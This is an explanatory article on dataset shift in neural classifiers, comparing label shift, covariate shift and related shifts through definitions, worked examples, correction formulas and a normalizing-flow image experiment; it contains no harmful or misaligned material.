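# Label shift and covariate shift in neural classifiers: which does more damage, and how to tell them apart

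## Kinds of dataset shift and their names

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a classifier learns from and the data it is later used on. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into a fixed set of classes; a neural classifier does this with a neural network trained on labelled examples. The usual methods of training and testing assume that both sets of data follow the same probability distribution. In practice they often do not, for example when spammers change their habits, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a classifier trained in a city where an illness is rare is used in one where it is common.

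Most of the research has focused on two such changes. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Covariate shift concerns the inputs (a "covariate" is an input variable in statistics). Some authors use the term for any change in how inputs look, and others for a much narrower condition. Whether covariate shift harms a classifier more than label shift depends a good deal on which meaning a study uses.

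### One joint distribution, two factorisations

Write x for an input and y for its class. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Dataset shift in the widest sense means that p(x,y) differs between the source data, from which the classifier learns, and the target data, on which people use or test it. The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

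p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

In the product p(x)p(y|x), p(x) describes how common each input is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each class given the input. In the product p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the class prior, the share of each class in the population, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. The basic kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

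Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. This happens to a spam filter when an email address leaks and the share of spam in the inbox rises from 50% to 80%, but the spam messages read the same as before. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. In medicine, where p(y) is the prevalence of a disease, it is also called prevalence shift.

Covariate shift in the strict sense means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected much of the early work, and Amos Storkey's opening chapter gives an example. Suppose a model predicts a person's five-year risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits, and then public smoking is banned. The ban changes the distribution of smoking habits but not the risk for a person with given habits, if one sets passive smoking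 aside, as Storkey does.

Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different label or probability. For example, when doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, a patient whose reading has not changed may now be diagnosed with it.

### How the definitions came to compete

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the name "covariate shift" in 2000 for cases where the input density at evaluation differs from the density in the observed data. Storkey's chapter described related cases, including prior probability shift, sample selection bias and domain shift, which is Storkey's term for a change of measurement. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining" for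 much the same idea. They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift: some required p(y|x) to stay fixed, one required it to change, others mentioned only a change in the data or the inputs, and one paper contained two definitions that were not equivalent.

Their remedy was a set of formal definitions that agree with the three above, apart from a causal condition and a broader definition of concept shift. However, the body of the paper defines prior probability shift with p(x|y) fixed, while the closing summary defines it with p(y|x) fixed. The second version cannot be a separate category, because the class prior is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs. If p(y|x) stays fixed and p(y) changes, then p(x) must have changed too, which makes it a case of strict covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025)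 uses the same definition of label shift.

In research on data streams, the general term for dataset shift is concept drift. "Real" drift is a change in p(y|x), and "virtual" drift is covariate shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) still uses the terms this way.

### Which causes which

Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify problems by causal direction and define covariate shift only for X→Y problems and prior probability shift only for Y→X problems. In an X→Y problem, the inputs determine the class. Their example is credit-card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem, the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Many later authors drop this causal condition from their definitions.

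A cause can change without changing the mechanism by which it acts. If a disease becomes more common, p(y) rises, but there is no reason for its symptoms in a patient to change, so p(x|y) stays fixed and the result is label shift. Strict covariate shift in the same setting would require both p(y) and p(x|y) to change in exactly the proportions that keep p(y|x) fixed. In an X→Y problem, p(y|x) is the mechanism, so it stays fixed when p(x) changes, and the result is covariate shift.

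Finding the causal direction requires more than inspecting the data. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If a photograph of a skin lesion is labelled by biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the label, so the disease causes the image. If a dermatologist labels the same photograph "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at it, editing it could change the label, so the image causes the label. Identical inputs can therefore belong to a Y→X problem or an X→Y problem, depending on who labelled them and how.

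### Why the marginals do not settle it

Checking whether p(x) or p(y) has changed does not tell the two shifts apart, because either shift can change both marginals. In an invented example, half the patients at a winter clinic have flu, and fever affects 80 per cent of those with flu and 20 per cent of those without. In one version of the following spring, the share of patients with flu falls to 20 per cent. In another, flu is still as common in the population, but a new telephone service keeps some feverish patients at home, choosing them by fever alone.

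| | Source | After label shift | After strict covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with flu | 50% | 20% | 39.2% |
| Share of patients with fever | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Fever among patients with flu | 80% | 80% | 65.3% |
| Fever among patients without flu | 20% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Flu among patients with fever | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Flu among patients without fever | 20% | 5.9% | 20% |

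Both kinds of shift change both marginals, p(x) and p(y). Label shift changes p(x) because the share of patients with fever depends on how many have flu. Strict covariate shift changes p(y) because fewer patients now come from the group in which flu is common. Here both shifts give the same new share of patients with fever, so an evaluator who sees only unlabelled target patients cannot tell them apart, although one implies that a fifth of the patients have flu and the other nearly two fifths.

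*Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives an example with a two-valued input and a continuous label, in which the share of one input value rises from about 16 to 40 per cent. Label shift and covariate shift can both account for the rise, but they lead to clearly different label distributions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Tests that do distinguish them need target labels or some further assumption.

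Strict covariate shift usually changes p(y), but not always. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with two clusters of inputs centred at −2 and 2, which move to −1 and 1 while the curve for p(y|x) stays symmetrical about zero. If the clusters are equally large, each class gains in one cluster what it loses in the other, so its share stays at half.

The clinic example also shows a weakness of the causal condition, which Tasche's formal definitions do not include. Flu causes fever, so this is a Y→X problem, yet the telephone service produces covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. This happens because selecting cases by their inputs alone preserves p(y|x), whatever the causal direction. Similarly, discarding honest transactions from a fraud dataset to balance the classes preserves p(x|y) and creates label shift in an X→Y problem. Causal direction is a good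 guide to which distributions are likely to change naturally, but not to how people change datasets.

### Where noisy photographs belong

Researchers most often study a change in inputs by corrupting test photographs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for instance, tests robustness under covariate shift with a standard benchmark of 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, blur, snow and image compression. In an appendix to *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) also call added Gaussian noise covariate shift, although their main text separates "prior shift" from "conditional shift".

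Adding Gaussian noise means adding an independent random amount, usually small and as often negative as positive, to every pixel. If an experimenter does this to every photograph, the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same, so p(y) is fixed. The photographs in both classes look different, so p(x|y) changes, which makes this a class-conditional shift. It is also covariate shift in the strict sense if p(y|x) stays the same, which depends on the data.

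Adding noise to the inputs can change p(y|x), as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 0.5. At x = 0.5, the probability of the right-hand class is about 88 per cent. If noise raises both variances to 1, that probability falls to about 73 per cent, because more members of the other class now have values near 0.5. The more likely class at each point stays the same, but the probabilities change, so this is not strict covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay fixed.

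A photograph of a cat with light speckle noise still clearly shows a cat. When the class is beyond doubt both before and after the corruption, p(y|x) hardly changes, which is the best defence of calling image corruption covariate shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* makes a similar point about cars, whose definition does not depend on the weather in which they are photographed. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) explicitly assumes that some operation can recover the clean image from the corrupted one with only a small error. As long as that holds, the corrupted image retains the information about the class. The assumption fails under heavy noise, but the benchmark still uses the clean photograph's label for an image that a person might no longer recognise.

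Other taxonomies classify the same operation differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift in a Y→X problem as a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. If we treat the animal as the cause of the photograph, noise counts as concept shift under this definition, even when the meaning of "cat" hasn't changed. In Storkey's taxonomy, noise comes closest to domain shift, in which a hidden original stays the same but the map from it to the recorded input changes, as when a camera moves from a bright room to a dark one. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls it "anti-causal features shift" and gives different imaging equipment as the example.

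Even careful authors can mislabel a class-conditional shift as covariate shift. To show that covariate shift can hurt a classifier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues move one of two clusters from 1.5 to 0.5 and state that p(y|x) is unchanged, but the optimal boundary they draw moves. When all errors count equally, the optimal boundary between two classes lies where p(y|x) crosses one half, so it cannot move while p(y|x) stays fixed. The drawing makes sense only if each cluster still belongs to one class after the move, in which case p(x|y) and p(y|x) have both changed. "Class-conditional shift" is also the safer name for noise and blur, which are covariate shift only in the loose sense of any change in how inputs look.

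### The medical vocabulary

Castro and colleagues thought the general terms were too coarse for medical images and proposed five of their own. Their main addition is a third variable for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly. This variable lets them distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanners, even though both may look like a change in p(x|y) or p(x).

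| Name in Castro and colleagues | What changes | Causal direction | Rough general equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Anatomy of the people examined | Image causes label | Covariate shift | Older patients |
| Annotation shift | Labels that annotators give to the same image | Image causes label | Concept shift | New grading policy |
| Prevalence shift | Share of each disease class | Label causes image | Label shift | Different balance of cases and controls |
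| Manifestation shift | Anatomy within each disease class | Label causes image | Conditional shift | A disease that takes another physical form |
| Acquisition shift | Image obtained from the same anatomy | Either | Domain shift | Different scanner or protocol |

Several of these shifts can occur together. In one of their examples, researchers train a model to outline brain tumours on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine, mostly of older patients, and a hospital then wants to use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines on patients of different ages. This combines acquisition shift, from the change of machine, with population shift, from the change in patients. Gaussian noise in a photograph is closest to acquisition shift, because it degrades the recording without changing the object photographed.

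The five differ in how easily they can be corrected. According to Castro and colleagues, a predictor remains valid under population shift as long as the training data cover the new patients, and prevalence shift has a known correction, but annotation and manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about what has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of changes in p(x|y), grouping them with label shift and covariate shift as problems that existing methods can often partly solve. It is pessimistic only about changes in p(y|x), and Moreno-Torres and colleagues likewise call concept shift the hardest kind. These rankings don't measure how many extra mistakes an uncorrected classifier makes, and a shift that is easy to correct can still do a lot of damage if nobody notices it.

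### Noise in inputs, noise in labels

Input noise distorts the photograph but not its label. Label noise means that some photographs, even clear ones, have wrong labels. It changes p(y|x) for the recorded labels but not p(x). Suppose an input belongs to the first of two classes with probability 95 per cent, and annotators flip one label in ten at random. The recorded label is then the first class with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent.

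Theoretical work separates the two in the same way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats each label as a random draw from p(y|x), so label noise belongs to that distribution. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) starts from wrong labels and treats covariate shift as a separate extension, in which checked and noisy samples may have different input distributions but share the same conditional distribution of labels. A study of "noisy data" may therefore be about concept shift or class-conditional shift, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

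### Which side of the comparison changes

The definitions so far compare two distributions without specifying which one the classifier learned from, a distinction that matters in experiments. A test-time shift changes only the data the model is tested on, as with the corrupted photographs in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. A training-time shift alters what the model learns from and tests it on ordinary data. Khorasani and colleagues shifted the training data in this way, using both class imbalance and input noise. Discarding examples of common classes to balance a training set is also a training-time shift, and Storkey describes the practice as deliberate dataset shift.

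Swapping the training and test distributions can change the problem completely. A model trained only on clean photographs and tested on noisy ones meets arrays of pixels that its training distribution would practically never produce. A model trained on noisy photographs has at least had the chance to adapt to noise, and the clean images it is tested on lie within the range of what its training distribution could produce. The difference is even greater for label noise. Wrong labels in the training set may lead the model to learn something false, whereas wrong labels in the test set only distort the measurement of its accuracy. If one test label in ten is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90 per cent.

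### Mixed shifts

A real shift need not be purely label shift or purely covariate shift, and theorists have defined several mixtures. In factorizable joint shift, the ratio of the target distribution to the source distribution is a function of x alone multiplied by a function of y alone. It reduces to label shift when the function of x is constant, and to strict covariate shift when the function of y is constant. Tasche shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the same two steps in reverse. Generalized label shift requires only that label shift hold for some representation of the inputs, such as the features that a network computes from an image. Tasche also shows that generalized label shift is a case of factorizable joint shift when that representation keeps all the information in the input about the class. *Estimating and Explaining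 Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduced sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features can change together while the distribution of the remaining features, given the labels and those few features, stays fixed.

Noise is hard to describe as one of these mixtures. In a factorizable joint shift, the relative likelihood of an input under two classes can change only by a factor that is the same for every input. In the example with two bell curves, noise changes it by a different factor at every x, so no combination of a label shift and a strict covariate shift can reproduce the effect.

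## What probability theory predicts for each shift

Each kind of shift leaves one distribution unchanged, so we can predict part of a classifier's performance without new labels. The table gives the consequences at test time for a fixed classifier, meaning one that is not retrained or adjusted.

| Shift | What stays the same | Consequence for a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Inputs within each class | The recall of every class stays the same |
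| Strict covariate shift | Class probabilities given the input | The chance of a correct answer on any given input stays the same |
| Class-conditional shift | Class proportions | Recall can change, and so can the chance of a correct answer on a given input |

### Accuracy under label shift

The recall of a class is the probability that the classifier gives the right answer on an input from that class. It depends only on the classifier and on p(x|y), and label shift changes neither. Write r(y) for the recall of class y and q(y) for its share of the target data. A target input belongs to class y with probability q(y), and the classifier then gets it right with probability r(y). Adding up over the classes gives

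accuracy = Σ q(y) r(y)

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) recommends a more general version called expected cost, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and weights each class by its prevalence. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, expected cost equals 1 minus accuracy.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.95 on class A and 0.60 on class B. With equal classes, its accuracy is 77.5%. If A's share rises to 80%, accuracy rises to 88%, and if A's share falls to 20%, accuracy falls to 67%. Because accuracy is an average of the recalls, weighted by class share, no label shift can bring it below the lowest recall, here 60%. That minimum can still be far below the accuracy on the source data. If A makes up 99% of the source data, accuracy there is 94.7%, and it would fall by almost 35 points on a target population consisting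 only of B.

With two classes, A and B, label shift changes accuracy by the change in A's share multiplied by A's recall minus B's recall. When the recalls are equal, label shift has no effect on accuracy. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker came close to this case in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes, then varied the first class's share of the test data from 10% to 90%. Accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%.

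Those figures are stable, but the network could have done better. When the first class made up 90% of the test data, the network scored 88.5%, while a program that always answered "first class" would have scored 90%. Correcting for the new proportions raised the same network's score to 92.0%. We can therefore measure the harm of a shift by how much accuracy a classifier loses or by how far it falls short of the best possible accuracy on the new data, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

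### Precision can collapse while recall holds

Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct. Unlike recall, it depends directly on the class proportions. In medicine, the recall of the diseased class is called sensitivity and the recall of the healthy class specificity. By Bayes' theorem,

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

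Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, consider a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. At a prevalence of 50%, its precision is also 90%. If an airport tests 1,000 travellers, of whom 10 are infected, the test finds 9 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy travellers, so only 9 of the 108 positive results (8.3%) are correct. Accuracy is 90% in both populations because recall is 90% for both infected and healthy people.

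At the same time, the share of negative results that are correct rises from 90% to 99.9%. Whether this label shift is harmful therefore depends on how people use the results. An airline that wants to keep infected passengers off a flight may be satisfied, but most of the people it turns away will be healthy.

All of this assumes that p(x|y) is fixed, which is often doubtful in medicine. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of correctly identifying a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of correctly identifying a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at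 low prevalence, these ratios would mean 93% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

The most likely explanation is that the patients differ. A specialist clinic's patients are more likely than a family doctor's to have the disease, and those who have it are sicker, which makes it easier to detect. In that case prevalence and p(x|y) have changed together, so the recall formula gives the wrong answer with the old recalls. Murad and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including imperfect reference tests, and an association across studies cannot show which is responsible.

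### Correcting for a known new prior

If p(x|y) is fixed and the new class proportions are known, a classifier's probabilities can be updated without retraining. Bayes' theorem gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) for the source data, and the same equation holds for the target data with q in place of p. Since p(x|y) is the same in both, Saerens and colleagues set the two expressions equal and obtain

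q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σ [q(k)/p(k)] p(k|x)

where the sum runs over all classes k. In words, multiply each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of classes A and B gives an input a 60% chance of belonging to A. If A's share then falls from 50% to 20%, the ratio of new share to old is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. Multiplying these ratios by the original probabilities of 60% and 40% gives 0.24 and 0.64. Dividing 0.24 by the sum of the two gives A a corrected probability of 27%, so B is now the more likely class.

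Without the correction, the classifier's probabilities are wrong even if its accuracy has not changed. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which two equally common classes become 20% and 80% of the data. Inputs that an ideal source classifier scores at 50% now belong to the more common class 80% of the time.

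The correction requires calibrated scores, which is a weaker requirement than knowing p(y|x) for every input. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) defines a classifier as calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same scores, each class occurs at a rate equal to its score. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the same formula holds for groups of inputs with similar scores, so calibrated scores can remain calibrated after the correction even if the classifier is mediocre.

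Neural networks often fail to meet this requirement. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) treats poor calibration as the main obstacle to using the formula with modern networks, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes classifiers as often over-confident. Over-confidence may not reduce accuracy until the prior changes. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and a network reports 99% for A on inputs where the true probability is 75%. A is the right answer at either figure. If A's share falls to 20%, the true probability drops to 43%, so the answer should be B, but correcting the reported score gives 96%, so the network still chooses A.

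The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left the probabilities for some classes systematically too high or too low. Adding a separate adjustment for each class worked better.

The correction can also increase calibration error. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the calibration error on the target data is at most twice the source error times a condition number, plus a term for errors in the estimated class ratios. The condition number is the largest ratio of new to old class share divided by the smallest. For a change from 50/50 to 80/20, it is 1.6/0.4, or 4.

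The formula also requires that every class in the target data appeared in the source data, since otherwise its old share is zero, and that the new shares are known. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that the new shares can be estimated accurately from data. Few researchers seem to make any such adjustment. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 publications using the same medical datasets as theirs explicitly mentioned recalibration.

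*Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) offers a weaker remedy for cases where p(x|y) may have changed too. The method adjusts the predictions so that the average probability for each class matches its known share of the target data. If the adjustment is the right one for the chosen measure of probability error, it is guaranteed to reduce that error under any type of shift, unless the averages already match. It is not guaranteed to reduce the number of wrong answers.

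### How much an uncorrected prior can cost

The recall identity also limits how badly an ideal learner can do if nobody corrects it. Suppose the learner finds the best possible classifier for training data with class prior a, and then meets test data with prior b and the same p(x|y). Call this classifier f_a, and call the best classifier for the test data f_b. The argument has three steps:

1. The error of f_a under b is the sum of b(y) times its error rate on class y. Replacing a(y) with b(y) increases each term by at most the largest value of b/a, so the error of f_a under b is at most max(b/a) times its error under a.
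2. Under a, no classifier beats f_a, so the error of f_a there is at most that of f_b.
3. By the same reweighting, the error of f_b under a is at most max(a/b) times its error under b, which is the Bayes error under b.

Putting these together,

error of f_a under b ≤ max(b/a) × max(a/b) × Bayes error under b

The product of the two maxima is the condition number of Podkopaev and Ramdas. For a change from 50/50 to 80/20 it is 4, so the uncorrected classifier's error is at most 4 times the lowest achievable error, the Bayes error. If the classes overlap so little that the Bayes error is 0.1%, the uncorrected classifier errs on at most 0.4% of inputs. If the classes do not overlap at all, a prior change of any size adds no error, as long as every class appeared in the training data.

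This is the best theoretical support for the claim that prior change is harmless, but it depends on two conditions. The condition number must be modest, and a change from 50/50 to 99/1 raises it to 99. The learner must also be close to ideal, because if its training error exceeds the minimum by ε, the bound grows by max(b/a) × ε. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the training data and a network misses half of that class's examples, although they are perfectly recognisable. The training error is only 0.5%, but if the class makes up half of the test data, the error is 25%, fifty times as high.

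*The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026) proves a different bound, on the Bayes error itself. When the prior moves away from equal classes, the Bayes error changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the class shares. For a move to 80/20, this allows a change of up to 60 percentage points. The bound does not tighten as the classes move apart, so it cannot explain why changing the prior has so little effect when they are well separated.

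### Two bell curves

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate label shift with two classes whose inputs are single numbers, normally distributed around −1.5 and +1.5 with variance 0.5. The classes are equally common in training, but the right-hand class makes up 80% of the test data. The best boundary in training is at zero. In general it lies where the two curves, each multiplied by its class share, have the same height. With means at −m and +m, the move to 80/20 shifts it to

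x = −0.5 × ln(4) / (2m)

which is −0.23 when m is 1.5. It moves to the left because the right-hand class is now the better guess in doubtful cases.

The table gives the resulting error rates, along with those for means of −0.5 and +0.5, where the classes overlap heavily. The first number in each pair is the share of the right-hand class.

| Training prior | Test prior | Error, means at ±1.5 | Error, means at ±0.5 |
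|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.7% | 24.0% |
| 50/50 | 80/20 | 1.7% | 24.0% |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 1.3% | 15.8% |
| 80/20 | 50/50 | 2.2% | 32.7% |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 3.1% | 49.5% |

When the classes are well separated, a classifier that doesn't adapt to the 80/20 prior has an error of 1.7%, about 0.4 points above the 1.3% it could reach by adapting. When the classes overlap, the gap is about 8 points. The shift doesn't raise the unadapted classifier's error in either case, because a boundary at zero gives both classes the same recall. But when the classes overlap, that classifier does worse than always guessing the common class, which would be wrong only 20% of the time.

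Label shift can do more damage to a classifier trained on unequal classes. With means at ±0.5, the best boundary for an 80/20 prior correctly identifies 95% of the common class but only 39% of the rare one. Reversing the proportions then raises the error from 15.8% to 49.5%. With means at ±1.5, where the classes overlap less, the same reversal raises it from 1.3% to 3.1%.

### Comparing shifts of equal size

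To compare the harm each shift does, we need a way to make the shifts equally large. A common measure of their size is KL divergence, which is the average, over the target data, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's target probability to its source probability. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

KL divergence splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use this chain rule to measure different kinds of shift on one scale:

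KL(x,y) = KL(y) + KL(x|y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

The rule follows because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Under label shift, the total equals KL(y) because KL(x|y) is zero. Under strict covariate shift, the total equals KL(x) because KL(y|x) is zero. Under a class-conditional shift with fixed class proportions, KL(y) is zero, so the total equals KL(x|y).

In the flu clinic, where the share of patients with flu fell from 50% to 20%, the label shift measures 0.193 nats. Of this, 0.066 nats come from the change in p(x), the share of patients with fever, and 0.126 from the change in p(y|x) (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The covariate shift with the same change in fever measures only 0.066 nats. The two shifts look the same without labels, although the label shift is nearly three times as large.

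The change from 50/50 to 80/20 in the bell-curve example is also 0.193 nats. For normal curves with variance 0.5, moving both means by a distance d gives a KL divergence of d², so moving them by 0.44 produces a change of the same size. The next table compares changes of 0.193 nats, all starting from equal classes. "Fixed" is the error with the old boundary, and "best" is the lowest possible error after the change.

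| Change | Means at ±1.5: fixed | Best | Means at ±0.5: fixed | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Prior moves to 80/20 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Both means move 0.44 to the right | 3.5% | 1.7% | 27.9% | 24.0% |
| Each mean moves 0.44 towards the other | 6.7% | 6.7% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Each mean moves 0.44 away from the other | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

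With well-separated classes, moving both means to the right does more harm than the prior change on either measure. The move about doubles the error, from 1.7% to 3.5%, while the prior change does not change it. With overlapping classes, which shift is worse depends on the measure. The move raises the error by 4 points and the prior change does not raise it, but failing to adapt adds 4 points of error after the move and 8 after the prior change.

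The last two rows show that a shift's direction matters at least as much as its size. Shifts with the same KL divergence can make the classes nearly indistinguishable or easier to separate. If we add a second input that has the same distribution in both classes, the best boundary is a vertical line in the plane. As both classes move up or down, parallel to that line, the KL divergence grows without limit but the error does not change.

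KL divergence limits the extra error, but loosely. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a classifier's error can exceed the Bayes error when its model is wrong. If the model is correct for the source data and the true distribution is that of the target data, this excess is the extra error from failing to adapt. For a divergence of 0.193 nats, the general bound the paper starts from allows an excess of 60 percentage points. A change in class priors can reach that limit. If the inputs carry no information about the class, a classifier trained on almost exactly equal classes always picks whichever is slightly more common. If the other class then rises to 80% of the data, the classifier's error is 80%, whereas always picking that class would give an error of 20%.

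Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound for tasks with a low Bayes error, and show that wrong class priors alone are enough to reach this bound too. With a Bayes error of at most 1%, 0.193 nats still allows a shortfall of about 32 points. Their construction has three classes, two of which produce identical inputs. Those two make up about 33% and 1% of the target data, but the model's priors for them are about 17% each, slightly higher for the rarer class. The model therefore gives every such input the rarer class's label. The condition number here is about 33, which is why a low Bayes error offers so little protection.

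Such calculations need distributions that are known exactly, as in the generated-image experiment of Khorasani and colleagues. For ordinary photographs, KL divergence has to be estimated, and the bell curves suggest that even a perfect estimate would not be enough to predict the damage.

### Why strict covariate shift harms real networks

Since strict covariate shift cannot move the optimal boundary, a classifier that knows p(y|x) perfectly needs no correction when p(x) changes.

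Even the best classifier can lose accuracy under covariate shift, because the new inputs may be harder to classify. A fixed classifier's error is its chance of being wrong at each x, averaged over the input distribution. In the example with means at ±1.5 and equally likely classes, the best classifier is wrong 23% of the time at x = 0.2 and half the time at x = 0. Selecting only inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 leaves p(y|x) unchanged but raises the error from 1.7% to more than 23%. Retraining cannot reduce this error, because the remaining inputs are ambiguous.

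Real networks also only approximate p(y|x). Heiser and colleagues point out that covariate shift can make a classifier underperform unless it is Bayes-optimal. Training favours a good fit where source inputs are common, because mistakes where they are rare add little to the loss. If the target data are concentrated in one of those rare regions, the mistakes there reduce accuracy much more.

With the vertical boundary, the original flaw can be small enough to miss in testing. Suppose both inputs have variance 0.5 within each class, the class means are at ±1.5 on the first input, and the second input carries no information about the class. If a network gives the second input a tenth of the weight of the first instead of ignoring it, the boundary tilts slightly and the error on source data is 1.74%, compared with 1.70% for the ideal boundary. A test set of 10,000 examples could not reliably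 reveal this difference, because chance alone would typically move the measured error by about 0.13 percentage points.

Raising the second input by 5 in both classes produces strict covariate shift, because p(y|x) doesn't depend on the second input. The ideal classifier's error stays at 1.7%, but the network's rises to 4.1%. If the second input rises by 15 instead, the network mislabels half of the left-hand class, so its error reaches 25%.

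Covariate shift has a similar bound: a classifier's excess error over the Bayes error on the target data is at most max(q(x)/p(x)) times its excess error on the source data. Under label shift, the corresponding ratio for a class cannot exceed 1 divided by its training share, or 10 for ten equally common classes. The ratio for inputs has no such ceiling. An image that is common in the target data may have been almost impossible in the source data, and then good source accuracy guarantees nothing about how the network will classify it. The input ratios are also much harder to estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect label shift to be easier to handle for this reason, since it requires one number per class rather than a function of the whole input.

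## A controlled experiment on images from a known distribution

Khorasani and colleagues train a generative model on real photographs and study the images it produces, because they know the distribution of these images exactly and can alter it as they like. They conclude that class imbalance barely affects accuracy, while input noise of comparable statistical size is catastrophic. Their accuracy figures are informative, but they never measured the noise's statistical size.

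### How a normalizing flow assigns a density to an image

The generative model is a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list z with the same number of values. Training adjusts f until the values in the lists computed from real images resemble independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Running f backwards on new draws from that distribution produces new images.

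Because f is invertible, each image also has a density that anyone with the model can compute:

log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at x. The determinant of J measures how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = (x − 3)/2 halves all distances, so the density at x = 3 is half the standard normal density at 0, or 0.20 instead of 0.40.

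A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so for most functions of an image the determinant would be impractical to compute. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* with TarFlow, the flow that Khorasani and colleagues use. TarFlow cuts the image into 1,024 ordered patches. For each patch, a neural network computes a shift and a scale from the earlier patches only, and TarFlow subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. This makes J triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. TarFlow applies eight such blocks in sequence, reversing the order of the patches between blocks.

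### From densities to label probabilities

Khorasani and colleagues train one flow per class, which gives them p(x|y) for each class. (The settings in their appendix suggest a single flow that receives the class as an extra input, but this gives p(x|y) too.) They choose the class shares π(y) themselves, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) π(y) / Σ p(x|k) π(k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. For the generated images, this is the true label probability, and always choosing the most likely class gives the lowest possible error. The shift experiment uses flows trained on AFHQ, a collection of about 15,000 photographs of animal faces in three classes: cats, dogs and wild animals. Khorasani and colleagues put the Bayes error for the generated faces at 0.23%.

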